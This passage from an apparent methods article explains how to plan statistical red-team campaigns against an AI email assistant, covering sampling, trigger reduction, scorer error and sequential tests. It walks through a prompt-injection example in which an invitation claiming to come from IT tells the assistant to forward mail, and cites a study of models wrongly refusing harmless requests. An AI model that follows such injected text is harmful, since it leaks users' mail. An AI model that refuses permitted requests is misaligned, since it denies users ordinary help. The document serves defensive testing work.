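
between-case variance / N + within-case variance / (NK)

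The between-case variance is the variance of p across cases, and the within-case variance is the average of p(1 − p). The total number of runs is NK, so with a fixed budget the within-case term stays the same however the team divides the runs, while the between-case term shrinks as N grows. If writing cases takes no effort, the team should therefore run as many different cases as it can, once each.

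Both variances can be estimated from the campaign's results. A case fails its first run with probability 0.08, and the cases that failed their first run failed 52% of their reruns. The probability that a case fails twice in a row is therefore about 0.0415, which is also the average of p². Subtracting 0.08² from that gives a between-case variance of 0.0351, and subtracting 0.0415 from 0.08 gives a within-case variance of 0.0385.

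| Cases | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.1 points |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 1.9 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.5 points |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.8 points |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.4 points |

Even unlimited repeats of the same 600 cases would only reduce the standard error to about 0.77 points. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems came out the same way in all five runs. The possible gain in the invented campaign is larger, about 31%.

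The study also found that treating repeats as new cases produced intervals of the wrong width. Each model had 495 runs per prompt, and an interval that treated these as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. With proper intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to rank.

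Cases aren't free, however. A red-team case may need a mailbox, a set of documents and a scorer, which can take hours to build. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

K = √(within-case variance × cost of a new case / (between-case variance × cost of a run))

The best K for the campaign is about 5 if a new case uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, and 1 if it uses only as much as one run.

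Evidence from other benchmarks also favours more cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in scores on the exam benchmark MMLU to differences between questions, and so adds questions before adding prompt variants. *Position* (2025) recommends at least three wordings of each question and as many questions as the remaining budget allows. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between new programming tasks and repeats. They tried 16 model configurations, and in 15 of them their method produced narrower average intervals than choosing outputs uniformly at random. The median reduction was 30.6%.

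The cases also have to differ enough from one another. If the team generates its 600 cases from 20 templates, cases from the same template will tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, 600 cases give only as much information as about 154 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used this kind of calculation to predict the precision of a benchmark score. Its predictions were within a few percent of the precision it then measured on held-out data, both on a set of arithmetic problems and on SWE-bench Verified for a typical agent and at least two software projects.

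The team still needs repeats to decide how to repair a particular failure, though. It therefore uses 600 runs to estimate the average and 980 for diagnosis.

### Reducing a systematic fault to its trigger

The 18 systematic cases probably come from fewer than 18 faults. Suppose the team groups them and finds four. For each fault, it then uses delta debugging to look for the smallest input that still causes the failure. The tester removes part of the input and reruns the test. If the failure remains, the tester keeps the shorter version. Otherwise, the tester puts the part back and tries removing another.

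For example, a malicious invitation has eight sentences. The third claims that the request comes from the IT department, and the sixth asks the assistant to forward the mail. The assistant forwards the mail only if both sentences are present.

1. The team tries sentences 1–4 and 5–8 separately, and neither half works.
2. It divides the text into pairs. No pair works alone, but the invitation still works without sentences 1 and 2, so the team drops them.
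3. It finds that it can also drop sentences 7 and 8, then 4, then 5.
4. Sentences 3 and 6 remain, and the attack stops working if either is missing.

This takes 16 different candidates. The result isn't necessarily the shortest attack possible, but every remaining sentence is necessary to it.

If a fault occurs on nearly every run, one run per candidate is usually enough. If the agent happens to behave safely on that run, the shortened attack will keep some unnecessary text. It is worse if a version that works only occasionally happens to succeed, because the team will then discard a sentence that made the attack reliable. The team should therefore repeat the final version, and preferably some of the intermediate ones. With 16 candidates and ten confirming runs per fault, the four faults require 104 runs.

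*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) tested a similar compromise on software that assigns elevators to passengers and on a simulated robot. Its faster methods run a shortened input once, then make 30 more runs by default only when they need to check that the failure is still the same. On the elevator system, the shortened inputs reproduced the original failure more often than the full inputs did, and in three of the six scenarios they reproduced it every time.

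Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing events that added random variation without contributing to the failure. An agent might behave similarly, since a long task gives it many chances to take a different path before the dangerous step. If so, shortening the task could make some apparently sporadic failures repeatable. But elevators and robots are very different from language models, so testers should check this with each agent.

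Reduction can also lead to the wrong fault. *SEDCoT* (2026) gives the example of a program that crashes on the input "abc" and also crashes on "ab", but because of a different line of code. A tester who checks only for a crash will shorten "abc" to "ab" and investigate the wrong line. For the email assistant, the scorer should require the same harmful action with the same kind of recipient. Valle and colleagues handle the problem by clustering failures and checking that the shortened input stays in the original input's cluster.

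Delta debugging also works on the text that a language model reads. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it on six models that sometimes refused harmless requests. One model refused to explain how to "kill a python process". The method traced the refusal to the word "kill", and the model answered when the request said "terminate" instead. The researchers then wrote about 1,000 new harmless requests for each model around such phrases. Rewriting such phrases reduced mistaken refusals on existing benchmarks by 69% on average.

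The developer can't use that repair against an attacker, who chooses the words, but the method of generating new cases is still useful. Once the team knows that a malicious invitation needs a claim of authority and a request to forward mail, it can vary one element at a time. It might change who makes the claim, move the request to a shared document, or ask for a deletion instead. Testing 37 variants of each of the four triggers uses the remaining 148 runs. If the attack works through documents but not when it asks for deletions, the developer has a good idea of how far the fault extends.

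### Testing the repair on unseen variants

Suppose the developer now changes the harness so that the assistant can't forward mail to an unknown address, and repairs the other three faults in a similar way. Since a repair may work only on the original cases, the team tests the repairs on 300 variants that it wrote beforehand and kept from the developer.

This is a regression test, which checks whether a fault has survived or come back. If none of the 300 variants fails, the average failure rate over variants of this kind, across all four faults, is below about 1%. Each fault has only 75 variants, so the bound for any one fault is about 4%. If one of the 300 variants fails, the overall bound rises to about 1.6%, and the developer should examine that variant before discussing failure rates.

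The variants become less useful once the developer has studied the failures and changed the assistant again, because the repair can fit those 300 texts without covering others. The team then needs a fresh set. The red team should also attack the repaired version, because a fixed set can't adapt to the new defence.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends running each task 10 to 50 times and, for safety-critical tasks, requiring every run to succeed. This will catch a systematic fault, but an agent that fails at random 5% of the time would pass ten runs 60% of the time and 50 runs about 8% of the time. For less critical tasks, the guide allows a margin, such as requiring 80% success when the expected rate is 90%. With only ten runs, an agent whose success rate has dropped to 70% would pass this test 38% of the time.

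### Deciding which sporadic failures matter

The 30 less repeatable cases are harder to handle individually because many failed only once or twice. A developer who changes the prompt can't learn much by rerunning a single case with p = 0.1. The team therefore groups the cases by failure mode, such as deleting the wrong file, and measures the failure rate for each group. This makes sense if one repair could plausibly affect the whole group. The interval for that rate should allow for differences between cases, for example by resampling whole cases instead of single runs.

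To rank the failure modes, the team can follow Pan and colleagues, who approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. It also needs the exposure, which is how often the situation arises in real use. The figures here are invented:

| Failure mode | Failure rate | Requests per day | Cost per failure | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a duplicate reply | 20% | 1,000 | $1 | $200 |
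| Deletes the wrong file | 3% | 200 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Shares a document with the wrong person | 0.5% | 400 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

A team that looked only at failure rates would start with the duplicate replies. The cost of each kind of failure is usually a guess, and the average cost can mislead if most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous. The failure rates also need to come from requests like those in real use rather than from red-team cases.

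### Comparing before and after

Suppose the assistant deletes the wrong file in about 10% of a set of difficult deletion requests, and the developer hopes to halve that rate by changing the prompt. The number of runs needed on each side is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 10% to 5%, n is about 434, or 868 runs in total.

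| Fall in the failure rate | Runs on each side |
|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | about 100 |
| 10% to 5% | about 434 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

With 100 runs before the repair and 100 after, the team would detect a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5% about a quarter of the time. More often, it would conclude that a useful repair had done nothing. Large improvements take far fewer runs to confirm, which is another reason to prefer a fixed rule in the harness to a slightly better prompt.

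The team writes 434 new deletion requests and runs each one once with the old prompt and once with the new, alternating between them. Suppose it sees 43 failures with the old prompt and 22 with the new. The failure rate has fallen by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 8.3. The new prompt is very probably better, but the improvement could be small.

The same question arises when a company compares failures in real use. Pan and colleagues analysed California's records of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. By the usual formula for counts, this trend was 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the monthly counts varied more than the formula assumes, and correcting for this reduced the figure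 to 1.3. An agent's failures may also come in bursts, for instance when many users meet the same broken website. Comparing failure rates also requires knowing how many requests the agent handled, so the logs have to include successful requests.

### When the scorer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the scorer makes no mistakes. The first problem is that it can't judge some runs, such as those with a server error or a reply that the provider's filter blocked. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Security*, a survey of security tools, that Microsoft's PyRIT recorded such runs as failed attacks. They argue that this hides the most serious cases, because a reply is more likely to be blocked or cut off when the attack is working.

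Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the scorer can't judge 10 of the successes and 19 of the failures. If the team counts all 29 as failed attacks, the measured success rate is 4.0%. Leaving them out gives 4.1%, which is still below the true rate of 5%. A range is better, from 4.0% if none of the 29 succeeded to 6.9% if all of them did. With only 29 runs to check, a person can read the traces and probably narrow the range.

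The second problem is false alarms. When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate scorer can report more false failures than true ones. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a simple phrase-matching scorer that flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of unsuccessful ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, the scorer will report 45 real successes and 285 false ones in 1,000 attempts. These error rates are rough estimates, but the researchers had seen the problem in practice: most of the "successes" from a red-teaming tool were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

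They suggest sending every reported success to a second judge. If it recognises 85% of real successes and wrongly accepts 10% of false ones, about 38 real and 29 false reports remain. The two judges together miss more successful attacks than the first one alone. The calculation assumes that the judges make different mistakes, which two prompts to the same model probably wouldn't.

If the team knows the scorer's error rates, it can correct the average. Let s be the share of real failures that the scorer catches and f the share of safe runs that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

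true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to LLM judges. Suppose the campaign's scorer catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of safe runs. If the reported failure rate is 8%, the corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 5.7%. About 17 of the 48 reported failures would be false alarms.

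The correction depends heavily on f. If people had checked only 100 safe runs and found 3 false alarms, f could be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%, and the corrected failure rate anywhere from zero to almost 8%. Checking 1,000 safe runs and finding 30 false alarms would narrow the corrected rate to about 4.3% to 6.7%, before allowing for the other sources of error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and that testers can reuse the error rates on another model only if the judge makes the same mistakes there.

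A scorer that misses failures weakens the regression test too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in an agent that handled transactions, and reported no failures at all in one batch. Without human labels, a report of zero failures puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. If the team has measured that its scorer catches only 20% of failures, 300 runs without a reported failure give an upper bound of about 5%, rather than the 1% they would give if the scorer caught every failure.

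The formula corrects the average but doesn't show which reports are false, and rerunning the cases won't always show this either. If the scorer flags a harmless phrase that the assistant uses every time, the false alarm will recur in all ten reruns and look like a systematic fault. The team should therefore read at least one trace from each of the 18 most repeatable cases before it looks for a trigger. For some failures, a program can check the trace directly. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) separates such checks from the opinions of model judges. For example, if an agent claims to have updated a record, a program can check whether it called the necessary tool.

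### Stopping early

A team can sometimes stop a test early. If the first five runs after a repair all fail, the remaining 295 won't change the decision. But the team needs to set its stopping rule in advance. If it repeatedly applies an ordinary significance test and stops as soon as the result looks significant, it will raise too many false alarms. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14%.

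The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run. Suppose the team will accept the assistant if p is 1% and reject it if p is 10%, with a 5% risk of error each way. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run:

- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely at 10% as at 1%.
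- After a safe run, it multiplies the score by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.
- It rejects the assistant if the score rises above 19 and accepts it if the score falls below about 0.053.

An assistant that never fails passes after 31 runs, while a fixed-length test with the same error risks needs about 61. Two failures in quick succession are enough to reject an assistant. After one failure, it needs about 25 extra safe runs to pass. If its true failure rate is between 1% and 10%, the test may run longer, so the team should set a maximum number of runs.

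*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this method to agents and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that end without enough evidence. It reports that sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78% in trials with five models and three ordinary tasks. The reduction depends on how far the agent's true rate is from the dividing line, so other teams may not get the same reduction.

Bhardwaj also estimates that, without early stopping, detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for a complex run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The figure of 100 fits a drop from 90% to 80% if the old success rate is already known. If the team must measure both versions, it needs about 220 runs of each. Short tasks are far cheaper to test, and Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total.

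Two of his other ways to save on testing need more caution. The first compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as its pattern of tool use. It detected changes 86% of the time where pass/fail results detected none, but a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a failure. The second analyses old traces instead of running new tests, so it can't show what a new model will do.

Early stopping works better for deciding whether to release a new version than for estimating the failure rate, because it tends to inflate the estimate.

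### Retesting after a change

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful, but the two kinds of failure need different checks.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Prompt, tool or permission | The known triggers and some unseen variants once each, plus a sequential test of the sporadic failures that the change could affect |
| New model version | All of the above, plus a first pass with several hundred new cases |
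| No known change | A small fixed set every day |

One run of each known trigger is enough to check whether an old systematic fault has returned, but sporadic failures need the longer test. A new model also needs new test cases, because the old ones are based on the previous model's weaknesses.

The daily set is meant to catch changes that the provider doesn't announce. Bhardwaj imagines an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. If the team runs 50 tickets a day and raises an alarm at nine or more failures, it would raise one on about 97% of days after this drop and on fewer than 1% of days before it. A fall from 93% to 90% would usually go unnoticed on any one day, so the team should also add up the results over several weeks.

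### How much of the procedure has been tested

Several parts of this procedure have evidence behind them, but mostly from systems other than agents under attack.

| Step | Evidence | What its use on harmful agent actions assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New cases before repeats | Theory, and tests on programming and exam questions | Cases are independent and represent the uses of interest |
| Reducing a failure to its trigger | Elevator software, a simulated robot and refusals by chat models | The shortened task still contains the same fault |
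| Correcting for scorer error | Theory, applied to model judges | The scorer makes the same errors on the new version |
| Stopping early | Theory, and ordinary agent tasks tested by the tool's author | Runs are independent and p stays constant |

The two-stage design, in which the team reruns every failure but only a sample of the passes, is an inference from sampling theory. Published studies of agents more often run every case the same number of times, as Bjarnason and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues did. This gives every case its own estimate and avoids selecting cases by their first result. Running each of the 600 cases here ten times would take 6,000 runs, twice the whole budget.

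Bousetouane's study comes closer to a red-team campaign. It tested 47 combinations of agent and evaluator with ten adversarial conversations each, every one 50 turns long. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the testing tool, criticises red teaming as "often episodic" because a team may find a weakness once and never test for it again. He turns experts' attacks into tests that can run on every new version. The study reports the median of the ten conversations, which can hide sporadic failures. An agent that leaked a customer's records in three conversations and behaved well in the other seven could still have an excellent median.

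How to divide the 3,000 runs is also a matter of judgement. If nearly all of the 48 failures had recurred on every rerun, the team could have used the 868 runs it set aside for sporadic failures to test new cases instead. If almost none had recurred, it should have checked the scorer first instead of searching for triggers.
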